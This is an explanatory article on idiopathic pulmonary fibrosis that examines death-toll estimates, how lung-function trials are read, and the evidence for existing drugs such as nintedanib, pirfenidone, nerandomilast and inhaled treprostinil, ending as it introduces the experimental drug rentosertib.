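# Rentosertib and the unmet need in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis treatment

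## What is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and how many people does it kill?

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It mostly affects people past middle age, leaves them short of breath and usually kills them within a few years of diagnosis. The approved drugs slow the scarring but do not stop it. Rentosertib, an experimental pill from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, is one of several candidates to improve on them. Insilico used AI to find both the drug's biological target and the molecule itself, and a one-year trial began dosing patients in China in September 2026.

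### How the lungs scar

Oxygen enters the blood through the walls of millions of tiny air sacs, the alveoli. In IPF those walls thicken and stiffen, and researchers have long argued over why. Giulianelli, Cocconcelli and colleagues (2025), in *Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis, Today and Tomorrow*, describe the prevailing view that the lung is injured repeatedly and then heals abnormally. The injuries may be too small to notice. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, list cigarette smoke, polluted air, exposures at work, viral infections and traces of stomach fluid in the airways as sources of injury. Certain gene variants and the ageing of cells make the lining of the sacs less able to replace itself.

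Damaged lining cells release signals that attract immune cells and activate fibroblasts, the cells that maintain the lung's connective tissue. Some fibroblasts then turn into myofibroblasts, which contract and deposit collagen, the main protein in scars. This phase ends when a wound heals normally but continues in IPF, seemingly in part for mechanical reasons. Collagen stiffens the tissue, and the stiffness and the pull of the contracting cells together release more of a growth signal called TGF-β, which drives fibroblasts to make more collagen. Scarring can therefore cause more scarring, although Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) caution in *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* that the timing of this loop, and whether the disease depends on it, remain unsettled.

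Doctors used to think the scarring resulted from inflammation. But drugs that suppress inflammation or the immune system failed to help people with IPF, Yang and colleagues note, and some did harm. Researchers have since focused more on the repair process.

Tian and colleagues report that established scar tissue is generally hard to undo, but some activated fibroblasts, the cells that make it, can return to a less active state once the injury resolves or with treatment. A drug could therefore make these cells less active without removing the existing scar, so a company that talks of "reversing" fibrosis may not mean that the scar is going away.

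Stiff lungs take more effort to fill, and their thickened walls let less oxygen through. The first symptoms tend to be breathlessness on exertion and a dry cough, which develop so gradually that people may attribute them to age. Blood oxygen falls as the scarring spreads, and eventually the lungs can no longer supply the body with enough oxygen, a condition called respiratory failure. Some patients also have an acute exacerbation, a sudden and often fatal worsening of breathing that can occur even when the disease had seemed stable.

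### Who gets it, and how long they live

Doctors diagnose IPF most often in people aged 60 to 70, according to the FDA, the US drug regulator, and the scarring may advance slowly or quickly. *Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Mortality by Industry and Occupation* (Mazurek, Syamlal and Weissman, 2025) gives a median survival of three to five years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine gave three to four years in 2025 and two to four in a July 2026 announcement reported by Respiratory Therapy. Some of this variation probably reflects how early patients are diagnosed. A patient diagnosed after an early scan will appear to live longer than one diagnosed after years of breathlessness, even if the disease runs the same course in both.

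Most people with IPF die of it. Medthority, a medical education site, attributes 60% of deaths among patients to progressive lung disease. Other causes include coronary artery disease, blood clots in the lung and lung cancer. The share was higher in six clinical trials, where 77% of deaths were respiratory, according to *IPF*, a page for doctors from Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes two of the approved drugs. A decline lasting more than four weeks preceded 47% of all deaths, and a sudden decline of less than four weeks preceded 30%. Trials tend to exclude people with other serious illnesses, which may explain some of the gap.

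### The figure of 40,000 deaths

Press coverage of rentosertib in January 2026 put US deaths from IPF at about 40,000 a year. That figure dates back at least to October 2007, when Congress agreed to *H. Con. Res. 182* (2007), a resolution supporting an awareness week. Its preamble also lists more than 128,000 patients and more than 48,000 new cases a year, and cites no source for any of these figures. A similar resolution that the House passed in September 2005, *H. Con. Res. 178*, lists 83,000 patients and 31,000 new cases but no death toll.

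The patient numbers of 2007 can be reconstructed fairly easily from a study of US insurance claims from 1996 to 2000. *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a systematic review of how researchers count cases, reports that the study found 42.7 patients and 16.3 new cases per 100,000 people. In a population of 300 million, those rates yield about 128,000 patients and 49,000 new cases. These rates use the looser of the study's two definitions, which counted any adult with at least one claim under a diagnosis code that was not specific to IPF and no claim for a related lung disease on or after the date of the last claim with that code. Of the 1,943 people who qualified, only 387 also had a claim for a chest CT scan or a lung biopsy, the tests that doctors use to establish the diagnosis.

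Congress also described the new cases as "a 156-percent increase in mortality since 2001", which makes little sense. The figure may be a ratio mistaken for an increase, because 48,000 is about 155% of 31,000.

The figure of 40,000 deaths cannot be traced in the same way. An advocate may have inferred it from the number of new cases, because a disease that kills nearly all its patients within a few years will, if numbers hold steady, kill about as many people each year as it newly strikes, but this is a guess. A better figure was available at the time. In August 2007 researchers at National Jewish Health, a Denver hospital, published a study of national death records, and the hospital's press release, *Pulmonary Fibrosis on the Rise*, put deaths at about 15,000 a year as of 2003. After the singer and actor Robert Goulet died of IPF later that year, the hospital issued another release, *Goulet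 Death Highlights Untreatable Disease*, which put the toll at 40,000, "the same number as will die from breast cancer". Kevin Brown, the study's senior author, appears in both releases, and the second also quotes the head of the Coalition for Pulmonary Fibrosis, a patient group.

The figure stayed at about 40,000 from then on, but the disease it described changed. By the end of 2008 the Coalition was applying "as many as 40,000" to all pulmonary fibrosis, according to NonProfit PRO's *Coalition for Pulmonary Fibrosis Celebrates Landmark Year for Awareness, Advocacy, Research* (2008). U.S. Congress' *H. Res. 1072* (2018) did the same with "40,000 or more". Scientific American has used the figure for IPF alone, alongside an estimate of more than 200,000 patients. Pennsylvania House of Representatives' *HR249* (2025) also applied it to IPF and repeated the comparison with breast cancer. Because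 the figure did not change in 18 years, it is unlikely to be a real count.

### What death certificates show

Mazurek and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found IPF on 67,843 death certificates from 2020 to 2022, or about 22,600 a year. Doctors listed it as the underlying cause on 38,869 of them, about 13,000 a year, and as a contributing cause on the rest. Two-thirds of the dead were 75 or older, and 59% were men. The study covered only people with a recorded occupation, but they accounted for 97% of all deaths at age 15 and over, so the restriction can hardly explain a gap of this size.

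*Interstitial Lung Disease in the United States* (Grover, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,358 deaths in 1999 and 22,849 in 2024 whose underlying cause was in a group of lung diseases that includes IPF. Even this broader count is below 40,000. Much of the increase since 1999 comes from population growth and ageing, since the age-adjusted rate rose only from 4.2 to 5.1 per 100,000.

Death certificates can overcount or undercount IPF deaths. No diagnosis code is specific to IPF, so the count may include people with other scarring lung diseases. It may also miss people whose doctors left IPF off the certificate or never diagnosed it. But for the 40,000 figure to be right, doctors would have had to omit IPF from more than four in ten of the certificates on which it belonged.

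Estimates of new diagnoses provide a rough cross-check. BioSpace's *Boehringer Ingelheim Breaks Decade-Long Approval Drought in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports around 100,000 US patients and 30,000 to 40,000 new diagnoses a year. If the number of patients is roughly stable, then 30,000 to 40,000 people with IPF die each year from any cause. Using the shares above, lung disease would account for 60% to 77% of those deaths, or about 18,000 to 31,000. The familiar figure of 40,000 is therefore usable only as an upper estimate of deaths from any cause among people diagnosed with IPF. IPF is recorded as the underlying cause of about 13,000 deaths a year and as a contributing cause of nearly 10,000 more. The true toll may be higher, but the evidence for 40,000 is poor.

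Estimates of the number of patients are uncertain. New cases are hard to estimate because large studies are lacking, according to *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF)*, guidance from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Grover and colleagues cite US estimates from 14 to 63 patients per 100,000 people, or roughly 48,000 to 214,000 patients in a population of about 340 million. A figure of 100,000 is within that range but is only approximate.

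Worldwide estimates are weaker still. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, an article accompanying its trial results, gives a figure of "over 3 million people". The company's announcement of the same results said "approximately 5 million", a figure it was still using in July 2026. Five million patients would be about 60 per 100,000 people worldwide, close to the top of the US range, although the world's population is considerably younger than America's. Grover and colleagues also quote a general estimate of 8.2 per 100,000, which would imply fewer than 700,000 patients. Neither of Insilico's figures should carry much weight.

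### Measuring whether a patient is getting worse

The main measure in IPF trials is forced vital capacity (FVC), the most air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath in. The patient blows into a spirometer, which measures the volume in millilitres (mL). Doctors also express FVC as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Someone who blows 2,450 mL when 3,500 mL would be normal has an FVC of 70% of predicted. The percentage helps doctors compare patients of different sizes, because a loss of 100 mL is a larger share of a small woman's normal FVC than of a tall man's.

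Everyone's FVC falls with age. A healthy older adult loses very roughly 20 to 30 mL a year, while losses of around 200 mL a year are common in untreated IPF. At that rate, a patient loses less than 50 mL over a 12-week trial, a change small enough that the test's variability becomes a serious problem. The result depends on effort and technique, and a cough or a cold can spoil it. In GENESIS-IPF, the 12-week trial of rentosertib in 71 patients, two participants' readings differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of the trial.

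Individual gains over a few weeks are therefore hard to interpret. McCrear (2026), in *Inhaled LTI-03 for IPF*, reported interim figures for 24 patients in a trial of another experimental drug. After 12 weeks, FVC had risen in 8 patients, fallen by up to 5.7% in 11, and fallen by more than that in 5. The figures combined patients on the drug with patients on placebo, so nobody can yet tell how much the drug contributed to the gains, if at all.

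Researchers commonly estimate that the smallest change in FVC that matters to patients is 2 to 6 percentage points of predicted FVC. For the patient above, with a predicted value of 3,500 mL, that is 70 to 210 mL. The range is wide because FVC corresponds only loosely to how breathless people feel or how far they can walk.

FVC's link with death is stronger. Patients whose FVC drops by 10 percentage points or more over six months to a year are considerably more likely to die in the following year than patients whose FVC holds steady, and even a drop of 5 to 10 points is a bad sign. This is a major reason for using FVC as a trial's main outcome, as the FDA did when it approved the newest drug, nerandomilast. But the link does not prove that a drug that preserves some FVC will lengthen life by a corresponding amount. Nearly a third of the deaths in the six trials followed a sudden deterioration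 and nearly a fifth were unrelated to breathing, and slowing the average decline in FVC might not reduce either kind of death.

Trials therefore track other outcomes. One is DLCO, which measures how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. The patient inhales a trace of carbon monoxide, holds their breath for about ten seconds and breathes out, and a machine calculates how much the blood absorbed. DLCO falls as the walls of the air sacs thicken. It also falls in emphysema and in disease of the lung's blood vessels, both of which often accompany IPF, so it is less specific to scarring. But it can detect problems that FVC misses, because emphysema tends to keep lung volume up while gas exchange gets worse.

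Acute exacerbations and deaths matter most to patients but are the hardest outcomes to study, because few occur in a short trial. If one patient in ten had an exacerbation each year, we would expect only one or two exacerbations in a 12-week trial of 71 people, far too few to compare groups.

### What trials are for, and how to read their results

A drug normally passes through three phases of human testing. In Phase 1, researchers study whether people tolerate the drug and how the body handles it, usually in healthy volunteers. Insilico Medicine tested rentosertib in healthy volunteers in Australia, New Zealand and China. Phase 2a is the first careful test in patients. Researchers use this small, short trial to check safety and compare doses, and it may show early signs of benefit. GENESIS-IPF was a Phase 2a trial, designed primarily to assess safety. Phase 3 must establish whether the drug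 works, in more patients and over a longer time, and regulators usually base approval on it. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, GENESIS-IPF-3, on July 7, 2026. The company plans to enroll 320 patients, with 52 weeks of treatment.

In a placebo-controlled trial, patients are randomly assigned to receive either the drug or an identical dummy pill. If the trial is double-blind, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. The placebo-adjusted difference, which is the change in the drug group minus the change in the placebo group, measures the drug's effect. For the higher dose of nerandomilast, that difference was 68.8 mL of FVC after 52 weeks. BioSpace called this an improvement, but the FDA's phrase, a "smaller FVC decline", is more exact because patients on the drug still lost lung capacity on average, though less than patients on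 placebo.

Any such number is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and small trials produce wide intervals. The placebo group in GENESIS-IPF lost an average of 20.3 mL over 12 weeks, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. Because that range includes zero, the group's true average change might have been zero or a modest gain. Likewise, if the interval for a difference between two groups includes zero, chance alone could explain the difference.

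For events such as death, researchers report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of the event on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. If patients die at a rate of 10 per 100 a year on placebo and 7 per 100 on the drug, the hazard ratio is 0.7, meaning the death rate is 30% lower on the drug. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, so a ratio of 0.7 with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.2 would leave open the possibility that the drug has no effect on survival or shortens it.

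## What do the existing drugs achieve, and what do they leave undone?

In their main trials, the recommended doses of the three approved IPF drugs prevented roughly a third to a half of the FVC loss that patients on placebo suffered in a year. The claim that current therapies do little to halt the disease, which is common in coverage of new IPF drugs, understates this benefit. Still, none of the three halts the disease for the average patient, and it is much less certain whether they also lengthen life or make patients feel better.

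### Pirfenidone and nintedanib

The FDA approved pirfenidone and nintedanib in October 2014. Both are oral drugs that restrain fibroblasts. Nintedanib blocks several growth factor receptors, which weakens the signals that make fibroblasts multiply and turn into myofibroblasts. Pirfenidone lowers the production of TGF-β and collagen and reduces inflammation in laboratory studies, but researchers have not agreed on which molecule it acts on.

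The main evidence for nintedanib comes from INPULSIS-1 and INPULSIS-2, two identical trials published in 2014 with a total of 1,066 patients. Patients took nintedanib or placebo for 52 weeks, and none could take pirfenidone at the same time. In the first trial, FVC fell by 115 mL a year on nintedanib and 240 mL on placebo. In the second, it fell by 114 mL on nintedanib and 207 mL on placebo. Nintedanib reduced the annual loss by about 125 mL in the first trial and 94 mL in the second, or around half.

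Pirfenidone reached US patients later than its maker had hoped because its first two international trials had conflicting results. One found a smaller FVC decline on pirfenidone after 72 weeks and the other found no clear difference, so in 2010 the FDA asked for more evidence. ASCEND, the trial that settled the matter, followed 555 patients for a year. Patients on pirfenidone lost an average of 235 mL and those on placebo 428 mL. This difference of 193 mL is far larger than nintedanib's because the ASCEND average gave patients who died the worst possible value. That inflated the losses in both groups, and more so on placebo, where more people died. An analysis of the rate of decline put the difference at somewhat more than 100 mL, which is close to nintedanib's.

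In ASCEND, about 23% of patients on pirfenidone had no decline in FVC over the year, compared with 10% on placebo. Some of the patients who stayed stable on the drug would have done so without it, and a doctor cannot tell which ones.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that both drugs prolong survival. In the INPULSIS trials, 5.5% of patients on nintedanib died, against 7.8% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.12), so chance could explain the difference. For pirfenidone, pooled data from ASCEND and the two earlier trials gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.52 after one year (0.31 to 0.87). That interval excludes "no effect", but the result rests on 64 deaths among 1,247 patients, and no single trial produced it. Patient registries also show longer survival among people who take the drugs. This is weak evidence, since doctors may prescribe more readily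 to fitter patients, and a patient must survive long enough to start treatment.

Side effects are a large part of the problem with both drugs. In the INPULSIS trials, more than 60% of patients on nintedanib had diarrhoea, compared with fewer than 20% on placebo. About 19% stopped treatment because of side effects, compared with 13% on placebo. Nintedanib can also raise liver enzymes, a sign of liver strain. Pirfenidone causes nausea, rashes and sensitivity to sunlight. In ASCEND, 14% of patients on the drug stopped because of side effects, compared with 11% on placebo. Trial patients get more support and encouragement than most, so these rates probably understate how many stop treatment in ordinary practice. AJMC (2026) reports that many European patients delay starting treatment because of adverse effects.

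### How many patients take them

By 2019 only about a quarter of Americans with IPF had taken an antifibrotic, according to the trade magazine RT. The figure comes from PureTech Health, which is developing a modified form of pirfenidone and so has a commercial interest in showing that the existing drugs are hard to tolerate. But analyses of US insurance claims from 2014 to 2019, cited in *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Oldham, Maher et al., 2026), also found that many patients were not taking an antifibrotic.

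Insurance claims, unlike death certificates, have a code specific to IPF, but doctors often misapply it. Some of the patients who appeared untreated may therefore have had another lung disease, for which the drugs were not approved at the time. If so, a larger share of IPF patients received treatment than the claims indicate.

One in four is a reasonable estimate for 2019, but the figure may have changed since then. McCrear (2026), in *FDA Accepts Inhaled Treprostinil sNDA for IPF*, reports spending by Medicare Part D, the US public scheme that covers prescriptions for older people. Between 2019 and 2023, spending on nintedanib rose from $789 million to more than $1.8 billion, while spending on pirfenidone fell from $617 million to $93 million, mainly because of a drop in claims. This is good evidence that doctors switched from pirfenidone to nintedanib. Total spending on the two drugs rose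 by about a third, but that is poor evidence that many more patients with IPF started treatment, because the average cost per claim also rose and the FDA widened nintedanib's approval in 2020 to other progressive forms of lung scarring.

Specialist centres prescribe antifibrotics to a far larger share of their patients. In the trial that led to nerandomilast's approval, 84% of the US participants were already taking pirfenidone or nintedanib. Oldham and colleagues point out that most of the trial's sites were expert centres, and patients elsewhere are less likely to receive an antifibrotic. Side effects may therefore explain only part of the low uptake.

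### Nerandomilast after one year

Nerandomilast was the first new IPF drug in more than ten years. The FDA approved it in October 2025, and the EU followed on 15 July 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Jascayd (nerandomilast)* (2026). The drug blocks phosphodiesterase 4B (PDE4B), an enzyme that breaks down the signalling molecule cyclic AMP. When cyclic AMP builds up, cells make fewer of the growth factors and inflammatory proteins that promote scarring. The review *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis* adds that fewer fibroblasts turn into myofibroblasts and the cells contract less.

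Boehringer Ingelheim's Phase 3 trial, FIBRONEER-IPF, enrolled 1,177 patients in 36 countries. Researchers randomly assigned them to take 9 mg of nerandomilast, 18 mg of nerandomilast or a placebo twice a day. Unlike the nintedanib and pirfenidone trials, this one let patients continue their existing treatment. About 46% were taking nintedanib, 32% pirfenidone and 22% neither. The average patient was 70 years old, with an FVC of 2,843 mL, or 78% of predicted.

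After 52 weeks, patients' lung function had fallen by an average of 183.5 mL on placebo, 138.6 mL on 9 mg of nerandomilast and 114.7 mL on 18 mg, according to AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025). The difference from placebo was 44.9 mL for 9 mg and 68.8 mL for 18 mg, and neither confidence interval included zero.

For the average participant, 68.8 mL is about 1.9 percentage points of predicted FVC, just below the threshold of 2 to 6 points for a change that matters to patients. That threshold applies to changes in one person over time, and a small average difference can add up if it continues. If patients kept losing FVC at the rates seen in this trial, a typical patient would lose 10 percentage points of predicted FVC in about two years on placebo and a little over three years on the 18 mg dose. No trial has followed patients long enough to check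 whether those rates hold.

Most FIBRONEER-IPF patients were already on an antifibrotic, so the trial mainly measured what nerandomilast adds. Its 69 mL effect therefore doesn't show that it is weaker than nintedanib, whose effect was 94 or 125 mL. Patients on no background therapy lost 79 mL on the 18 mg dose of nerandomilast and 149 mL on placebo. That is a reduction of nearly half, similar to nintedanib's in the INPULSIS trials, but this group made up less than a quarter of the participants and the estimate is imprecise.

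Patients who took pirfenidone had only about half the expected level of nerandomilast in their blood. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, its guidance for doctors, suggests that pirfenidone increases the activity of an enzyme that breaks nerandomilast down. In these patients the 9 mg dose had no effect on FVC, while the 18 mg dose still had some. Regulators therefore advise doctors not to combine pirfenidone with the lower dose. About a third of the patients who received 9 mg were taking pirfenidone, so the trial's overall result for that dose understates how well it works in patients not taking pirfenidone.

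### Why the US label gives different figures

The US label gives slightly different numbers from the trial's main paper. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) reports average losses of 170 mL on placebo, 122 mL on 9 mg and 106 mL on 18 mg. The differences from placebo are 48 mL and 64 mL, compared with 44.9 mL and 68.8 mL in the paper.

The most likely reason is how the analyses counted patients who died before week 52. These patients have no FVC reading for that week, and leaving them out would make the results look better in whichever group had more deaths. The main analysis, which the European guidance also uses, assigned each of them the change at the 10th percentile of all the patients measured, a worse result than nine out of ten of those patients had. The FDA's label states that its figures account for mortality but doesn't explain how. However, a chart in the same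 label, for a sister trial of nerandomilast in other lung diseases, uses the last reading taken before a patient died. This method assumes a smaller loss, so if the FDA also used it for FIBRONEER-IPF, we would expect the average loss to be smaller in all three groups, which it is.

Neither set of figures is wrong. Their estimates of the drug's effect differ by 5 mL or less, which is small compared with the confidence intervals, each about 77 mL wide.

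### The follow-up to week 76

Patients stayed on their assigned treatment until the last participant had finished. *Nerandomilast in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Oldham, Azuma and colleagues, February 2026) reports the complete results. By week 76, the gap in FVC had widened to 97 mL for the lower dose and 124 mL for the higher dose.

| FIBRONEER-IPF | Placebo | 9 mg | 18 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
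| FVC change at week 52 (mL) | −183.5 | −138.6 | −114.7 |
| Difference from placebo (95% CI) | | 44.9 (6.4 to 83.3) | 68.8 (30.3 to 107.4) |
| FVC change at week 76 (mL) | −262.4 | −165.1 | −138.3 |
| Difference from placebo (95% CI) | | 97.3 (48.9 to 145.8) | 124.1 (75.7 to 172.6) |
| Exacerbation, respiratory hospitalisation or death | 26.2% | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Hazard ratio (95% CI) | | 0.92 (0.69 to 1.22) | 0.99 (0.75 to 1.31) |
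| Death | 10.7% | 9.2% | 6.6% |
| Hazard ratio (95% CI) | | 0.95 (0.61 to 1.49) | 0.66 (0.41 to 1.08) |

The widening gap is encouraging because it suggests that the benefit does not fade after a year, but some of the increase from 69 to 124 mL could come from changes in which patients were counted and how missing data were handled. Only 650 patients completed the week-76 measurement, in part because the trial recruited so quickly that many had not reached week 76 when it ended. The researchers also handled deaths differently at week 76, assigning no value to patients who had died, and their method in effect assumed that missing patients would have followed the same trend as others in their group.

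Nerandomilast did not delay the trial's most important clinical outcome after FVC, which was a patient's first acute exacerbation, hospital admission for a respiratory cause, or death. The hazard ratio on the 18 mg dose was 0.99, or almost no effect. Oldham and colleagues suggest that exacerbations and hospital stays are difficult to identify consistently across many countries, and no independent committee checked the local doctors' reports. Inconsistent reporting would tend to hide a real effect, but the trial still provides no evidence of benefit on this outcome.

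The drug did better on a measure closer to FVC. By the end of the trial, 29.6% of patients on the higher dose had died or lost more than 10 percentage points of predicted FVC, compared with 38.9% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95).

### Does nerandomilast lengthen life?

Fewer patients died on the 18 mg dose of nerandomilast than on placebo, 6.6% against 10.7%. Several reports have presented this large difference as a survival benefit. In 2025 Boehringer Ingelheim publicised an analysis that combined IPF with other progressive lung scarring. It found a lower risk of death among patients who took nerandomilast without another antifibrotic. Marlies Wijsenbeek, a trial investigator, called those findings exploratory in comments carried by RT. A fuller combined analysis followed in July 2026, and ConsultantLive's *Nerandomilast Reduces Mortality Risk in Pulmonary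 Fibrosis Analysis* reported 43% fewer deaths on the higher dose.

Most of the evidence behind that figure comes from people who did not have IPF. The sister trial, FIBRONEER-ILD, enrolled patients with other progressive lung diseases, and its hazard ratio for death was 0.51 on both doses (confidence interval 0.34 to 0.78). In IPF alone, the hazard ratio was 0.66 on the higher dose, but the confidence interval of 0.41 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. Shahzad, Afzaal and colleagues (2026) also found fewer deaths when they combined four trials in *Safety and Efficacy of Nerandomilast in Patients With Pulmonary Fibrosis*. However, they drew largely on the same patients and urged caution because there were few deaths.

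There is also a statistical reason for caution. Researchers who test many outcomes will eventually find a difference by chance, so they fix the order of testing in advance and stop formal testing at the first failure. Both FIBRONEER trials failed on the combined outcome of exacerbation, hospitalisation or death. Every later result, including the one for death alone, therefore needs to be confirmed by further research, however low its p-value.

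The estimate for IPF also depends heavily on late events. Between the first analysis and the last, average follow-up grew by about an eighth, deaths rose by 39%, from 75 to 104, and the results moved in nerandomilast's favour. For the combined outcome on the higher dose, the FDA's label, which counts only events in the blinded part of the trial, gives a hazard ratio of 1.17 rather than 0.99. The extra follow-up was only a few weeks, so a few more weeks might have changed the estimate again.

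The largest apparent reduction in deaths was among the 262 patients who took no background therapy. Their hazard ratio for death on 18 mg of nerandomilast was 0.26, which would mean a death rate about three-quarters lower. The confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.91, so the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 9% to 93%. The hazard ratio was 0.64 for patients on nintedanib and 1.12 for those on pirfenidone, and both intervals include 1, which means no effect. Patients without background therapy tended to have earlier disease, and perhaps nerandomilast does more at that stage. But small subgroups often produce extreme results by chance.

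ConsultantLive also reports, in the drug's favour, that patients with more nerandomilast in their blood were less likely to die. In IPF, however, many of the patients with low levels were taking pirfenidone, and patients on background therapy already had more advanced disease, so they might have died at a higher rate whatever their blood levels.

In their analysis of US patients, Oldham and colleagues note that nerandomilast's apparent effect on death is larger than expected from slower FVC decline, and they suggest that the drug may also protect patients in another way. Chance is a simpler explanation. The result in other lung diseases makes a real benefit in IPF more plausible, since the drug and the scarring process are similar. But nintedanib produced almost the same hazard ratio for death in 2014, and no placebo-controlled trial has since confirmed that it prolongs life.

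Experts disagree about whether patients should use nerandomilast in the meantime. Justin Oldham, who helped run the trial, told AJMC (2025) that using it as first-line therapy was "a no-brainer". The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen advises patients in its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills not to use the drug until it has been on the market for seven years, its usual advice for new medicines whose advantages it considers unproven. The disease kills most patients within five years, so most who waited seven would die without taking the drug.

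Taken alone, nerandomilast has milder side effects than nintedanib. At the higher dose, 9% of patients stopped because of adverse events, compared with 13% on placebo. The combination of the two drugs is much harder to tolerate, which matters because combining drugs is the obvious way to get more benefit from treatments with modest effects. Among patients taking both, 62% had diarrhoea and 23% stopped the trial drug because of adverse events, whereas 14% of those taking nintedanib with placebo stopped for that reason.

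### Inhaled treprostinil

Treprostinil, which doctors already prescribe for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, may be the next addition. Researchers became interested in it for IPF after patients with both conditions gained FVC in an earlier trial. According to CHEST Physician, it counteracts TGF-β and another growth factor in laboratory studies, so fibroblasts multiply less. Patients inhale it as a mist, 12 breaths at a time, four times a day.

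United Therapeutics, which makes inhaled treprostinil, ran two year-long Phase 3 trials in which about three-quarters of the patients were on background therapy. In TETON-2, with 593 patients, the median FVC loss was 50 mL on treprostinil and 136 mL on placebo, according to *Inhaled Treprostinil for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026). In TETON-1, with 598 patients, the median loss was 43 mL on treprostinil and 196 mL on placebo, as Nathan, Smith and colleagues report in *Phase 3 Trials of Inhaled Treprostinil for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. In the combined analysis, the advantage over placebo was 111.8 mL.

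| Drug and trial | FVC change on drug (mL) | FVC change on placebo (mL) | Difference (mL) | On background therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirfenidone, ASCEND | −235 | −428 | 193 | None |
| Nintedanib, INPULSIS-1 | −115 | −240 | 125 | None |
| Nintedanib, INPULSIS-2 | −114 | −207 | 94 | None |
| Nerandomilast 18 mg, FIBRONEER-IPF | −115 | −184 | 69 | 78% |
| Treprostinil, TETON-1 | −43 | −196 | 130 | 78% |
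| Treprostinil, TETON-2 | −50 | −136 | 96 | 75% |

The drugs can't be ranked from this table because the trials enrolled different patients and handled deaths differently in their analyses. The treprostinil rows also show medians, which are less affected by a few very poor results than averages are. The TETON trials estimated the difference between groups separately, so it does not equal the difference between the medians. Even so, treprostinil's effect on top of background therapy looks at least as large as nerandomilast's, and it appeared in two separate trials.

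Treprostinil also reduced clinical worsening, defined as death, hospitalisation for a respiratory cause or a fall of at least 10% in percent predicted FVC. The hazard ratios were 0.67 in TETON-1 and 0.71 in TETON-2. No earlier IPF drug in this account has such a consistent result on a combined outcome, but most of the benefit came from fewer large falls in FVC. Nathan (2026), in *Inhaled Treprostinil Reduces Recurrent IPF Events, With Steven Nathan, MD*, counted every such event in TETON-2 and found 54 large falls in FVC on treprostinil against 86 on placebo. There were 17 deaths against 23. Hospitalisations without an exacerbation were more common on the drug, at 45 against 34, while exacerbations that led to hospitalisation were less common, at 6 against 18. Nathan, who led the trials, has reported financial ties to United Therapeutics.

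Treprostinil's effect on exacerbations is promising but unsettled. Neither trial alone found a significant difference in the time to a first exacerbation. When the company combined the two trials, the risk of an exacerbation was 48% lower on treprostinil, according to Respiratory Therapy.

In TETON-1, cough affected 55% of patients on treprostinil and 33% on placebo, a drawback in a disease that already makes people cough. About 41% of patients on treprostinil stopped taking it before the trial ended, compared with 33% on placebo, and more than a quarter of all participants did not complete the final assessments. With so many results missing, the size of the FVC benefit is less certain than its confidence interval implies.

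The FDA accepted the company's application in September 2026 and expects to finish its review in late April 2027. Until then treprostinil remains an experimental treatment for IPF.

### Lung transplantation

Only a transplant replaces scarred lungs with working ones, and it can add years of life for suitable patients. US surgeons perform somewhat more than 3,000 lung transplants a year for all diseases combined, so even if every donated lung went to someone with IPF, most patients would not receive one. Many patients are also too old. Centres differ in their age limits, but few operate on patients much past 75, and two-thirds of the Americans who died with IPF from 2020 to 2022 were at least 75. Heart disease, cancer or frailty can exclude younger patients.

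Patients who do receive a transplant take drugs for life to stop the immune system from attacking the new lungs. These drugs leave them prone to infections and some cancers, and many eventually develop chronic rejection. Roughly half of recipients with IPF die within five or six years of the operation.

### The unmet need

The most obvious need is for a drug that stops the decline. In FIBRONEER-IPF, more than three-quarters of the placebo group were taking pirfenidone or nintedanib, yet the group's average FVC still fell by 184 mL in a year. Among the 70 Americans in the group, it fell by 258 mL. These figures may understate how well the older drugs work, since doctors probably encouraged patients who were getting worse despite treatment to join the trial, as Oldham and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the existing options were not enough for these patients. A drug that held average FVC steady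 for a year would be a clear advance, and one that raised it and kept it up would be better still. None of the approved drugs has done either in a Phase 3 trial.

FVC matters less to patients than living longer and avoiding acute exacerbations, the sudden deteriorations that often kill them. The evidence that any current drug achieves these goals is incomplete. A new drug that prevented exacerbations could meet this need even if its effect on FVC were unremarkable.

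Symptoms have improved least of all. Breathlessness, cough and fatigue did not differ significantly between nerandomilast and placebo after a year, according to AJMC. Gas exchange did not clearly improve either. Shahzad and colleagues estimated that nerandomilast raised DLCO by 0.84 percentage points relative to placebo, with an interval from −0.56 to 2.24. Patients may find it nearly impossible to feel a slower decline, because they can't compare their breathing with how it would have been without the drug, but they can easily notice the side effects.

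Tolerability is therefore part of the unmet need, alongside effectiveness. If only about a quarter of US patients start an antifibrotic, a drug no more effective than nintedanib could still do considerable good, provided people were willing to take it for years. It would help even more if patients could add it to their existing treatment without the interaction between pirfenidone and nerandomilast or the diarrhoea that nerandomilast causes when taken with nintedanib.

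## What is rentosertib, and how is it meant to work?

Rentosertib is a small-molecule pill that blocks TNIK, a signalling enzyme that none of the approved IPF drugs targets. Older papers and company statements call it INS018_055 or ISM001-055. The case for testing it in patients rested on laboratory evidence that TNIK takes part in several of the signals that turn fibroblasts into scar-forming cells.

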